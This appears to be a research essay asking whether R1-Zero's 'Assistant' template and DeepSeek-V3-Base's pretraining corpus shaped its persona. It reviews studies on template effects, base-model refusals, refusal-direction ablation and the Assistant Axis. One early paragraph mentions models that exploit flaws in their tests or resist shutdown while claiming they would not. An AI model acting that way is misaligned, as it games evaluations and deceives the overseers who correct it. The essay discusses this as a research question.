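DeepSeek deliberately kept its template sparse. By nostalgebraist's reasoning, a model whose character is left blank infers one from its training corpus, which by then included a lot of writing by and about chatbots. A fuller description, such as one of a blunt Victorian mathematician who works alone, would have made R1-Zero less likely to default to a familiar chatbot.

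The two theories differ over what was present at the first step of training. For Marks and colleagues, it would be a set of possible assistants, some more likely than others, from which training selects. For nostalgebraist, it would be closer to an assistant role with hardly any traits, and the model would fill in the traits as it writes. If nostalgebraist is right, the no-persona view is nearly correct that R1-Zero started without traits, but wrong that it started without a role.

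A reader replying to *the void* raised an objection that applies to both. Some models exploit flaws in their tests or resist being shut down, but when asked, they say they wouldn't. The reader concluded that the character a model takes on in training may not simply be the assistant developers described. By the same reasoning, knowing that DeepSeek called the speaker "Assistant" isn't enough to tell us what sort of character R1-Zero became.

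Marks and colleagues don't discuss R1-Zero, and nostalgebraist's comments are about chat assistants such as Claude. Their theories have implications for a run without SFT, but applying them takes an extra inference that nobody has confirmed by examining DeepSeek-V3-Base.

### Is "Assistant" only a speaker label?

An obvious objection is that this reads too much into one word. A conversation needs labels to mark whose turn it is. DeepSeek could have called the speakers A and B, and the mathematics results might have been the same.

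It helps to imagine other labels. What follows is reasoning about what the words suggest and not a result from any experiment.

Suppose the template ended with "Solution:". A base model would have seen this in textbooks and answer keys, where it usually introduces an impersonal argument that isn't a reply to anyone's request. The text might use phrases like "we obtain" and end when the argument is complete. It would be unlikely to include an apology, a question about what the problem meant or a check that the reader is satisfied.

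"Student" would suggest a person, but one with a different relationship to the questioner. A student usually answers someone who already knows the answer and is testing them. A model that continues a student's work accurately should sometimes make the errors that students make, even if it could avoid them, and it might sound less confident. Students may also show their work to earn credit, which would suit a template that requires reasoning before the answer.

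The label "Assistant" implies that the speaker treats a question as a request. The person asking wants the answer for some purpose of their own, and the speaker's job is to supply it, so an error is a failure at the job rather than an expected stage of learning. The label doesn't imply warmth or modesty, so R1-Zero's bare answers are compatible with it.

For a fair comparison, the rest of the template would also have to change. An impersonal solution can't think "in the mind", and nobody would normally say that a student "provides the user with the answer". The label is one of several phrases that describe the same relationship, so replacing it alone would leave most of the assistant framing intact.

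For a mathematics problem, though, the question itself may matter much more than the assistant framing. A quadratic equation strongly constrains what can sensibly come next. The label should have more influence when the answer can depend on the speaker's character, as with a question about a family quarrel or a request for something dangerous. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on constrained problems, not open requests like these, so if the label gave the model a particular character, it would have been hard to notice in the model's answers during training.

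A researcher could settle much of this without repeating DeepSeek's run by giving DeepSeek-V3-Base the same questions, mathematical and otherwise, under an assistant template, a student template and an impersonal one. If readers who hadn't seen the templates couldn't tell the responses apart, the reply would be right that "Assistant" did little more than mark whose turn it was.

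## How much a template changes what a base model does

Nobody seems to have published a test comparing how DeepSeek-V3-Base responds when prompted as an assistant, a student and an impersonal solver. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler test on their own machines, comparing the model's responses to questions with and without R1-Zero's template. They did the same with five smaller base models: three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and DeepSeek-Math-7B, an earlier DeepSeek model.

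The questions were 500 problems from MATH, a collection of school competition mathematics. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of presenting them:

- The R1 template is a close copy of the one DeepSeek used.
- The Qwen-Math template asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed final answer. It is a chat template, which, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, assigns a role to every message. Special markers separate the instructions, the user's message and the assistant's reply.
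- With no template, the model receives only the question.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then judged whether each response was an attempt to answer the question. Wrong or incomplete attempts counted, but irrelevant or random text did not.

Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate of the six models, and Liu and colleagues concluded that it is a "nearly pure base model". It answered more often with the R1 template, as did DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen2.5 models, by contrast, answered 100% of the time without a template.

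Liu and colleagues also measured pass@8, the share of questions a model gets right at least once in eight attempts. With a suitable template, every model produced enough correct answers for reinforcement learning to use. The Qwen2.5 models did best, even though DeepSeek-V3-Base is roughly a hundred times larger than any of them.

### Why both sides can use the DeepSeek result

The result without a template supports the view that R1-Zero started without a persona. If pretraining had made DeepSeek-V3-Base an assistant by default, it should have treated a bare question as a request, as the Qwen2.5 models did. Many attempts to reproduce R1-Zero have used Qwen2.5, so DeepSeek's own run probably started from a model less like a chatbot than most of those attempts did.

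But DeepSeek never trained R1-Zero without the template. The rewarded answers came from the base model with the template, and this combination answered questions much more readily than the base model alone. On this reading, a template of fewer than 60 words had some of the effect that people usually expect from SFT, even before the first reward.

These claims are compatible because one concerns the model and the other concerns the model in the setting where DeepSeek trained it. The experiment doesn't show whether the model was answering as an assistant. GPT-4o-mini gave credit for any attempt at an answer, so a textbook passage or a student's homework would also have passed. Liu and colleagues also didn't try a template that asks for an answer without mentioning an assistant, so the R1 template might have worked because it introduces one, or just because it makes clear that an answer comes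 next.

Their copy of the template also differs slightly from DeepSeek's because it adds the opening think tag after "Assistant:", so the model starts writing inside the Assistant's thoughts. DeepSeek's template stops at "Assistant:", and R1-Zero had to write the tag itself. The same researchers used the version without the tag in an earlier pilot, *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (2025).

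*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) reports that ending the prompt with an opening think tag helped models keep to the required format in preliminary experiments. DeepSeek-V3-Base may therefore have followed the format somewhat less reliably at the first step of DeepSeek's run than in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

### When a template makes a model worse

Liu and colleagues also tested the two Qwen2.5-Math models on five mathematics benchmarks, including the AIME. They added a fourth kind of prompt, which shows the model four worked examples before the question. The figures are average percentages of correct answers.

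| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| No template | 33.1 | 38.2 |

The larger model scored 69% on MATH500, one of the benchmarks, with no template and 0% with the R1 template. It still knew the mathematics, but the R1 template had either kept it from using that knowledge or led it to write answers that the grading program couldn't find. The averages don't distinguish between these two failures.

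Liu and colleagues suspect that pretraining is the cause. Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data included question-and-answer pairs from a chat model, and they suggest that Alibaba joined each question directly to its answer. A model trained this way would tend to produce a solution right after a question, and any text in between would make the prompt less like its training data. They describe such models as "SFT-like" even without a template, and warn against relying on them to reproduce R1-Zero.

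An experiment with Llama-3.2-3B offers some support. Liu and colleagues started with a published version that had extra pretraining on mathematical text and averaged 6.0% on the same five benchmarks. After they trained it further on questions joined to their answers, its score fell to 0.14%, much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored zero with the R1 template. Reinforcement learning with the R1 template then raised this second version to 20.7%, but the first version to only 14.8%. The model had apparently learned something useful from the joined data that didn't improve its scores until reinforcement learning had adapted it to the prompt.

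A change in accuracy under a new template isn't evidence that the model has taken on a new character. The R1 and Qwen-Math templates both name an assistant, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0.0% with one and 26.5% with the other, so the presence of an assistant can't explain the gap. Familiar wording and layout can have a large effect on accuracy.

### Different templates, similar scores

Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with each of the three prompts on each of four question sets, which ranged from 2,000 simple arithmetic problems to a varied collection of 57,000.

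Starting scores differed widely between prompts, but after reinforcement learning on a suitable set of questions, the model averaged about 40% with every prompt. The gain was roughly 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with the Qwen-Math template and 7 with no template. Liu and colleagues conclude that the template had destroyed an existing ability and that reinforcement learning rebuilt it. Someone who saw only the R1 run might instead conclude that reinforcement learning had taught the model most of its mathematics.

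With the badly matched R1 template, the model scored lower after training on narrow sets of questions than on a broad set. With the Qwen-Math template, training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, gave the best final result and nearly doubled the model's accuracy on much harder tests. Problems that easy couldn't have taught it competition mathematics, so the training must mostly have strengthened reasoning the model could already do.

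Some of R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME could likewise be recovery from an awkward prompt. That share is probably smaller than in the Qwen runs, because the R1 template suited DeepSeek-V3-Base.

Training can hide where a model started, which is the main lesson for the persona question. Three prompts, two with an assistant and one without, led to about the same accuracy. Liu and colleagues didn't compare how the trained models wrote, so we can't tell from their results whether the models' writing styles also converged.

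The pilot study found that a model may spend its early training learning to satisfy the prompt's format. The task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. An answer earned 1 if it was correct, 0.1 if it was wrong but properly formatted, and 0 if the scoring program couldn't read it. For the first 88 steps, Qwen2.5-3B mainly learned to finish on time and put its answer in the right tags. Its responses got shorter during this period, then grew longer as it tried more solutions. R1-Zero was also rewarded for format, so it may have spent part of its early training learning to fit the template.

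In the main paper, Liu and colleagues trace some of the growth in response length to GRPO. The formula, as they write it, divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, and one has 500 tokens while the other has 8,000. Each token of the longer answer receives a sixteenth of the penalty that each token of the shorter one does, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Their modified version, Dr. GRPO, removes this division and the division by the standard deviation. It kept wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy.

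This is a reason not to attribute all of the length of R1-Zero's answers to a thoughtful character. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's wrong answers to MATH questions averaged about 8,200 characters and its correct ones about 5,000. DeepSeek-V3-Base's averaged about 1,000 and 600. They note that harder questions may also need longer answers, so the bias in the formula is only one possible cause of the gap.

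### Self-questioning before any reward

Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3-Base the 500 MATH questions with the R1 template and found that its responses already contained self-reflection. They searched the responses for 15 phrases such as "double-check" and "think again", and had GPT-4o-mini judge the responses separately. They counted a question only if both methods found self-reflection. They left "wait" out of the search because it gave too many false positives, though it also appeared in the model's responses.

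The three printed responses sound quite different. In one, about a trigonometric sum, the model writes, "Aha! I can use this". In another, about Pascal's triangle, it writes, "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." In the third, a word problem about dog walkers, it proposes to "check if we made an error".

People joke about an "awkward silence" in forum posts and comics, but no company would design an assistant to do so in the middle of a calculation. The response about dog walkers could come from a textbook. Liu and colleagues chose these examples, so we can't tell how common each voice was. But the examples fit the idea that the template produced somebody who answers questions and left that person's identity open. Marks and colleagues would describe this as a range of possible characters, and nostalgebraist as a role with its traits left blank.

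The template might have encouraged the self-questioning, since it mentions thinking "in the mind" and, in this version, ends inside the thinking section. But Liu and colleagues report no comparable count for DeepSeek-V3-Base without the template. The template alone isn't enough to produce self-reflection. In their pilot, Llama-3.1-8B showed none with the R1 template, while DeepSeek-Math-7B wrote "let's try again". They attribute such differences to pretraining data.

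R1-Zero's responses showed self-reflection more often than its base model's, but this didn't reliably make them more accurate. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes showed self-reflection and sampled 100 responses to each. For nearly half of these questions, the responses with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without, which suggests that phrases like "let me check" can be partly a matter of style.

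### What a description adds to a label

An informal test of a much older model gives better evidence that a prompt can make a base model write like an assistant. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) studied whether base models refuse harmful requests. A commenter on the post reports trying this with Pythia-12B, a research model trained on the Pile, a public corpus assembled before ChatGPT existed.

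With plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels, Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests and often produced nonsense. The refusal rate rose to 100% when the commenter added two sentences in front that introduced "a curious user and an artificial intelligence assistant" and described the assistant's answers as helpful, detailed and polite.

Many of the refusals were what Kissane and colleagues call incompetent refusals, where the model claims that it doesn't understand or can't help. They sound more like the limited chatbots of 2020 than a modern assistant declining on principle. Another reader couldn't find examples of such refusals in the Pile. The model may have inferred how an artificial assistant would talk from stories and other writing about computers.

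The comment doesn't include a refusal rate for harmless requests, so the described assistant might have refused everything. Even so, the description changed the model's behaviour far more than the labels had, without ever mentioning refusal. The model's training corpus contained no ChatGPT output, so chatbot text isn't strictly necessary for assistant-like behaviour.

R1-Zero's template falls between these two prompts because it gives the Assistant a job but no traits. The jump from 13% to 100% therefore does not apply directly to R1-Zero.

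The choice of label may matter too. One commenter suggests that a base model would predict much less scrupulous behavior from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". Nobody in the discussion tested this, but Kissane and colleagues changed a label for practical reasons. Google's base model Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given Google's own chat template, so they renamed the replying speaker from "model" to "assistant" and added colons after the labels. The colons may have helped as much as the new name.

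Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, measured self-description more directly by asking eight base models and their instruction-tuned versions questions about themselves. Another model checked the responses for disclaimers, such as "I'm just a language model", and for claims to have feelings or experiences. With their chat templates, the instruction-tuned models gave disclaimers in 53% of responses and claimed feelings or experiences in 1%. In plain text, the same models gave disclaimers in 36% and claimed feelings or experiences in 15%. A template can therefore change how a model describes itself without changing its parameters.

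The base models gave disclaimers in 12% of their plain-text responses. Maczan didn't try base models with a chat template, the combination that would be most informative about R1-Zero's first step.

### The prompts that later work used

Researchers who followed DeepSeek's recipe have chosen prompts mainly for practical reasons, such as whether a program could grade the responses. The prompts differ a lot in how much assistant framing they include, but the researchers can all call their method zero RL.

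In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models, using one of two prompts for each. The four models weakest at following instructions received only "Question:", the problem, "Answer:" and "Let's think step by step.", with no persona. The other six received a chat template that began "You are a helpful assistant." Zeng and colleagues chose the simpler prompt because the more complex one had made weak models write irrelevant text in early trials, which destabilised training. They were not trying to avoid a persona.

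All four models trained with the role-free prompt improved. Llama-3.1-8B's average score on mathematics tests, for example, rose from 10.6% to 22.0%. The model also verified its work and listed possible cases about three to four times as often as before. So reinforcement learning can increase self-checking without an assistant in the prompt, which makes self-checking poor evidence of an assistant persona.

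Zeng and colleagues tested every model on IF-Eval, which measures how well models obey explicit instructions, before and after its mathematics training. Their figures show an average gain of 6.8 points for the four models with the role-free prompt and about 5.3 points for the six with the assistant prompt. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different models, with the weaker ones in the role-free group. But it gives no sign that models need an assistant in the training prompt to become better at following instructions.

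Zeng and colleagues also found that strict format rules can harm training. When they penalised responses that didn't put the final answer in a box, Llama-3.1-8B optimised for the layout and never learned to answer correctly, so they rewarded correctness alone. DeepSeek's format reward evidently didn't cause this failure in R1-Zero, perhaps because its base model was much stronger and could follow the template from the start.

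Prompts in other projects range between these two. *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same role-free wording for Qwen2.5-1.5B. *DUET* (2026) gives Qwen3 base models user and assistant markers but no description of either speaker. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) combines the two approaches in its prompt for small models, which includes "You are a helpful assistant" and then labels the text "Question" and "Solution". *RLPR* (2025) puts DeepSeek's wording in an opening system message and adds chat markers, so the prompt introduces the assistant twice.

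*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has the most assistant-like version. This is a different Zeng and Huang, at the Chinese company Tencent. They wanted zero RL to work for writing and casual conversation as well as mathematics. They kept most of DeepSeek's template and added a request to summarise the thinking in the answer, which would have discouraged the bare answers that R1-Zero gave.

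About a tenth of the Tencent researchers' 340,000 prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT. The researchers kept the earlier turns of longer conversations as context, which presumably included ChatGPT's replies. They scored the responses to these prompts with a reward model they had trained to match human preferences. Their run was "zero" in the sense that it had no SFT stage, but an assistant was present in the template, in some of the prompts and in the responses that the reward model scored highly. In R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, an assistant was present only in the template.

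### An experiment that swaps the template

The best way to find out how much the template contributed would be to train copies of one base model on the same questions with the same reward, changing only the template. One template would describe an assistant who helps a user. A second would have two speakers with no such relationship, perhaps just A and B. A third would have only a question and an answer, with no speakers. All three should ask for reasoning first and use the same tags, because the Qwen results show how much layout alone can matter.

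Liu and colleagues have already done about half of this experiment. They varied the template while keeping the model, questions and reward fixed, but they measured accuracy rather than character. Compute needn't be an obstacle either, since they trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model to score 43.3% on the AIME in 27 hours on eight graphics processors.

Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) may come closest to supplying the missing half in *PerMix-RLVR*. They trained the same starting checkpoint with GRPO on mathematics problems, either with ordinary prompts or with a randomly chosen persona added to each prompt. They then measured accuracy on MATH500 and consistency in role-play.

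| Model | MATH500 accuracy (%) | Role-play consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.5 | 3.19 |
| Trained with ordinary prompts | 46.8 | 3.06 |
| Trained with varied personas | 47.1 | 3.41 |

The two trained models are almost equally accurate, but one is clearly better at staying in character. The roles in a training prompt can therefore affect a model in ways that its mathematics score doesn't show. However, the study isn't a template swap, and it measures how well a model plays a part when asked rather than the character it has by default. The starting model may also have had some instruction training, although Oh and colleagues label it "Base".

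They also give a simplified formula for what this training does to style. If $s$ is a style of writing, $c$ the prompt, $x$ the problem and $\mu(s,x)$ the chance that the original model solves the problem in that style, then the ideal result of training is

$$\pi^*(s \mid c) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s \mid c)\,\big[1 + (e^{1/\beta} - 1)\,\mu(s, x)\big]$$

The first factor is how likely the prompt made that style before training. The bracket is larger for styles that solve the problem more often, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model.

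Suppose an assistant template makes an assistant-like style 80% likely and a textbook style 20% likely, while a role-free template does the reverse. If both styles solve 30% of problems, the brackets are equal and the percentages don't change, so the two runs would end with the same accuracy but very different styles. If the assistant-like style solves 30% and the textbook style only 10%, then with a very small $\beta$ the assistant-like share rises from 80% to about 92% with the assistant template and from 20% to about 43% with the role-free one. Real training is messier, but the experiment can test the formula's prediction that the template's influence should last longest in traits that don't affect whether the answer is right.

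Researchers would need to look for those traits before, during and after training, and mostly outside mathematics. They could ask each model who it is, whether it has feelings, and what to do about a family quarrel. They could also record how often it refuses harmful requests, asks for clarification, or calls itself an AI. Maczan also found patterns in models' internal activity that predict disclaimers. A similar method might detect a persona while a model is doing algebra, when its text shows little sign of one.

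Each trained model should also be tested under the other two templates and with no template. If the model trained without speakers wrote like an assistant even without an assistant template, that style must have come from pretraining or the reward. If only the model trained as an assistant wrote that way, the template would be the cause. If all three sounded alike both before and after training, DeepSeek's choice of the word "Assistant" probably made little difference to R1-Zero.

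## What base models have already learned about assistants

A template can only call up a character that the base model has learned to write. If a short template was enough to turn DeepSeek-V3-Base into a helper, the pretraining corpus must have contained helpers for it to learn from. They could have got there in three ways:

- Developers sometimes add instruction-like data on purpose, meaning requests or questions followed by suitable responses.
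- Web crawls pick up chatbot text by accident, because people post chatbots' answers online.
- People helped each other in writing long before chatbots existed. Tutors explained homework, strangers answered questions on forums, and novelists invented butlers, secretaries and talking computers.

The source affects what kind of helper the model learns to be. A model that learned from chatbot text might call itself a language model and apologise, while one that learned only from forums might be just as helpful but write as a person answering in their spare time. Instruction data could produce either, depending on who wrote the responses.

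### Instruction data that developers add

Some recent base models train on a good deal of instruction data before post-training starts. Alibaba's technical report for Qwen2, discussed in the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too*, for example, lists "high-quality multi-task instruction data" as part of the pretraining corpus. Alibaba also used earlier Qwen models to write synthetic text for the corpus and to filter it. One commenter observes that the Qwen2 base models reliably follow a chat template and do about as well on standard benchmarks as the instruction-tuned versions. Similar data could explain why the later Qwen2.5 models answered every bare question.

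SFT trains a model to predict the next token in example responses. If developers put a million example dialogues into the last part of pretraining, the model can learn much of what SFT would have taught it. Another reader replied, correctly, that such a model is still a base model because it only learns to predict the next token, and developers can still sell it as one. Zero RL on that model skips the SFT stage, but may still build on similar training.

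The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes its training data, does this openly. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a "midtraining" stage that follows the main pretraining run and uses a much smaller, carefully chosen set of text. Ai2 included instruction data at this stage to prepare the model for post-training, taking some of it from the equivalent mix for its previous model, OLMo 2. The timing matters because, according to research that Ettinger and colleagues cite, models memorise most strongly what they see near the end of training.

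### What DeepSeek has disclosed

DeepSeek describes its corpus of plain web pages and e-books in a single paragraph of the supplement to the *Nature* paper. Guo and colleagues write that DeepSeek added no synthetic data, but that some pages contained "a significant number" of answers generated by OpenAI models, and that the base model may have acquired knowledge from them indirectly.

DeepSeek says it did not intentionally include synthetic data from OpenAI in the cooldown, the last phase of pretraining, when developers often switch to their best data. It says all the data it used in that phase came from web crawling.

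If this is accurate, DeepSeek didn't do what Alibaba and Ai2 did, and any chatbot text got into its training data by accident. The paragraph doesn't mention human helpers, but any large collection of web pages and books has many examples of them.

The disclosure is useful but omits the quantity. "A significant number" of answers could still be a tiny share of 14.8 trillion tokens, and outsiders can't count them because DeepSeek hasn't released the corpus. The word "intentionally" also doesn't rule out instruction datasets that people had posted on ordinary web pages, where a crawler would collect them.

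On the other hand, Guo and colleagues wrote "answers", and an answer usually appears with its question. A page with both has the same arrangement as R1-Zero's template, a request followed by a chatbot's response. Even a modest number of such pages might teach a very large model what to write after "Assistant:". DeepSeek raised the matter because the model might have learned about the world from OpenAI's models, but didn't discuss whether it might also have learned how to behave.

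Users' reports that DeepSeek V3 sometimes said it was ChatGPT are better known but much weaker evidence. Those users were talking to the chat model, which had been through SFT and further reinforcement learning and could have learned the name from that later data. R1-Zero started from the base model and was not trained on that data. The reports would be relevant to R1-Zero only if DeepSeek-V3-Base also claimed to be ChatGPT when prompted with R1-Zero's template.

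### How much chatbot text is on the web

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated how much of the web now contains text that a language model wrote or revised. They ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for pretraining. They corrected for the detectors' mistakes, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022, when there was very little AI text.

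The share was near zero before 2022 and about 24% in August 2026. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. These figures imply a share of roughly 11% in January 2025, just after DeepSeek released V3.

The share in DeepSeek's corpus was probably lower. Developers tend to combine many years of crawls, and most of those years came before ChatGPT. For example, *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a 15-trillion-token corpus built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, only a few of which date from after ChatGPT's release. AI text is also most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it accounts for 27.5% of pages on the least-connected sites and 11.6% on the most-connected ones. If DeepSeek's quality filters favoured well-known sites, they would have removed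 some of the AI text.

More importantly, most of this text may not depict an assistant. If the owner of a dog-walking business asks ChatGPT for a home page and publishes the result, the page contains no user, question or assistant. A model that trains on it learns something about ChatGPT's prose but very little about its role. Visokay and colleagues count both such pages and posted chats as AI text, so their figure doesn't measure how often a base model sees a request followed by a chatbot's reply.

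Penedo's team at Hugging Face found a similar trend while building FineWeb. In a passage included in *FineWeb*, a forum thread started by verylazyminer, the team explain that models trained on the most recent crawls had performed unusually well. They wondered whether synthetic text was part of the reason, so they tracked a rough indicator of it and found a steep increase. They cautioned that such a simple test couldn't show that ChatGPT's answers had improved the data. But the result does show that developers collecting web text by mid-2024 could see the change in their own data.

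### Base models that refuse

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues tested whether base models refuse harmful requests, a trait people usually credit to post-training. They gave 100 harmful requests to Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B, and counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry".

On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for the chat versions. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, not just refusing whatever followed a speaker label.

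The next question was whether base and chat models refuse by the same internal means. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Kissane and colleagues averaged these over 32 harmful instructions and 32 harmless ones, then took the difference:

$$r = \mathrm{mean}(h_{\text{harmful}}) - \mathrm{mean}(h_{\text{harmless}})$$

This "refusal direction" $r$ points from harmless towards harmful. Adding a multiple of it to the activations should make a model refuse more. To remove it, they subtracted the part of each activation that lies along it:

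$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. They calculated one direction from each chat model and another from its base model, and tried both on the base models.

Adding either direction raised the base models' refusal rates to over 88%. In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, removing the direction nearly eliminated refusals, as it does in chat models. So in these two models, post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that formed during pretraining.

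Meta collected LLaMA 1's web data before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so its corpus can't have contained ChatGPT's refusals. The base model still refused about half of the harmful requests when the prompts added only the labels "USER:" and "ASSISTANT:". Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. In the two newer base models, many refusals already read like a chatbot's. Removing the refusal direction from the LLaMA 1 base model didn't stop it refusing, which suggests that its refusals depend on more than one direction.

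Older human writing may be enough to teach a model that helpers sometimes say no, and chatbot text may then teach the modern way of saying it. This explanation would fit the results well, but Kissane and colleagues don't claim to have shown it. LLaMA 1 was the only older model they tested, and it was less capable in general, sometimes just repeating the instruction. Its refusals might differ because the model is weaker rather than because its corpus is older.

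The researchers also didn't know what was in the newer corpora, and learned only from a comment on their post that modern pretraining data may be filtered or partly synthetic. Google had filtered Gemma 2's corpus to remove "unwanted or unsafe utterances", and a model that rarely sees people comply with harmful requests might refuse for that reason. The commenter who suggested this withdrew it as the main explanation because LLaMA 1 refuses too, but still thought filtering might help explain why newer models refuse so eloquently. Qwen 1.5's base model surprised the researchers by handling Alibaba's chat template, including its special markers, without any trouble. Its corpus probably contained similar text.

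DeepSeek says that chatbot text got into DeepSeek-V3-Base's corpus by accident, and that it did not deliberately include instruction data. Gemma 2 is probably the closest match of the three, since the same commenter thought that Google hadn't trained it on text from larger models. If the two models are similar enough, DeepSeek-V3-Base would have refused some harmful requests in a chatbot's voice before any post-training. That would be a clear character trait that R1-Zero's reward did not measure. Nobody seems to have tested whether the base model refuses such requests, though it would take only a few hundred prompts.

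### Helpful people first, AI later

Refusal is one trait. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the whole character inside three chat models, then asked how much of it base models already had. They built their measure in three steps:

1. They had each chat model play 275 roles, such as a jester, a consultant or a ghost. In each role, it answered 240 questions under five different prompts, for 1,200 responses. They also collected 1,200 responses from the model as its normal self.
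2. They averaged the activations over the responses for each role, keeping only those in which the model had really taken on the part.
3. They subtracted the average of all the roles from the average for the normal assistant.

In symbols,

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \bar{h}_k$$

where $\bar{h}_k$ is the average activation for role $k$. The resulting direction $v$ is the Assistant Axis. Evaluators, tutors and consultants are near the assistant end. Ghosts, hermits and bards are near the other.

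Lu and colleagues tested two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, by taking the axis from the corresponding chat model and adding it to the base model's activations as it generated text. A base model won't reliably answer a question about itself, so they gave it the start of a sentence to continue, either "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 continuations of each at every steering strength and had another model sort them into categories.

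Pushing the models towards the assistant end made their text describe supportive and professional work, such as that of therapists and consultants, more often and a religious or spiritual purpose less often. Self-descriptions as friendly, kind or helpful also became more common. Lu and colleagues conclude that the chat models' assistant comes mainly from helpful human characters already present in base models, and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training.

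This evidence supports both sides of the R1-Zero debate. R1-Zero skipped most of the post-training that would have taught it that it was an AI, so it may never have acquired the most distinctive feature of a modern assistant. But it wouldn't have needed post-training to play a competent professional who solves other people's problems, and its template describes that role without mentioning AI.

However, people write "My job is to" far more often than chatbots do, so the prompt itself favours a human speaker. The axis also came from a chat model, so the result shows only what that direction does in a base model. The base model might represent AI assistants along another direction that nobody looked for.

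The two studies also seem to disagree about Gemma 2. Kissane and colleagues found that the 9-billion-parameter base model often refuses like a chatbot, while Lu and colleagues found helpful human characters in the 27-billion-parameter one. Most of the difference probably comes from the prompts. Kissane and colleagues used a user's request and an assistant label, whereas Lu and colleagues used the start of a personal statement. A base model can have learned both characters and write whichever one fits the prompt. R1-Zero's template has two labelled speakers and a request, so it is closer to the prompt that produced the chatbot.

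Lu and colleagues also ran the chat model's role-play responses through the base version of Gemma 2 27B. The main ways in which the base model's activations varied between roles were nearly identical to the chat model's. Because the chat model had written the responses, this shows that the base model can tell the characters apart, but not that it would play them unprompted. Still, post-training didn't have to build these distinctions from nothing.

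### Does R1-Zero's prompt need instruction data?

The day after DeepSeek released R1, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at Ai2, suggested that R1-Zero's method depends on what the base model's corpus contains. In *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (Interconnects, 2025), he wrote that most base models ramble and never produce the token that ends a response. DeepSeek avoided this by prompting R1-Zero to put its answer inside tags. But Lambert suspected that this wouldn't work on older base models whose corpora lacked ordinary instruction data. He thought a few instructions in the corpus would be enough, such as the mathematics instruction data in OLMo 2's final mix.

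If he is right, R1-Zero started with more than "zero" suggests, because the first step of reinforcement learning would have relied on something models usually learn in SFT.

Anthropic's 2021 models and Pythia needed fuller prompts than DeepSeek-V3-Base, which is some evidence that the training corpus matters. But DeepSeek-V3-Base is also far larger than those models, so the corpus may not explain all of the difference.

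DeepSeek's disclosure is harder to fit with the conjecture. If the corpus was plain web pages and e-books, the instructions must have been included by accident, in posted chatbot answers or in human writing such as exam papers and tutorials. Lambert could reply that this still counts, since he said only that a few instructions were needed, not that anyone had to add them on purpose. But every large web corpus contains some such text, including those from before ChatGPT, so on that reading the conjecture no longer predicts that older models would fail.

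A useful version of the claim is that a short template works reliably only if the training corpus contains enough requests followed by complete, well-organised responses, and that chatbots have made such text much more common.

### Olmo 3: a zero run with an open corpus

Ai2 has since made this easier to study by releasing Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a family of 7-billion-parameter models that it trained by reinforcement learning directly on the Olmo 3 base model. Most earlier zero RL projects started from models whose pretraining data was secret. Ai2 published everything, including the pretraining data, partly so that other researchers could study how that data affects the result.

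The corpus contains a lot of assistant-like text, most of it deliberate. The following amounts come from the 100-billion-token midtraining mix:

| Type of text | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|
| Instructions with responses | 6.1 |
| Reasoning written by other models | 8.3 |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9 |
| Synthetic conversations about mathematics | 0.9 |

The instruction data has two parts, which would teach rather different things. About 5 billion tokens come from Flan, a collection of older language-processing tasks reworded as instructions. Its answers are often short and impersonal. The other 1.1 billion come from data that Ai2 assembled for the SFT of an earlier chat model, Tülu 3. An Olmo 3 base model has therefore trained on SFT examples before anyone fine-tunes it.

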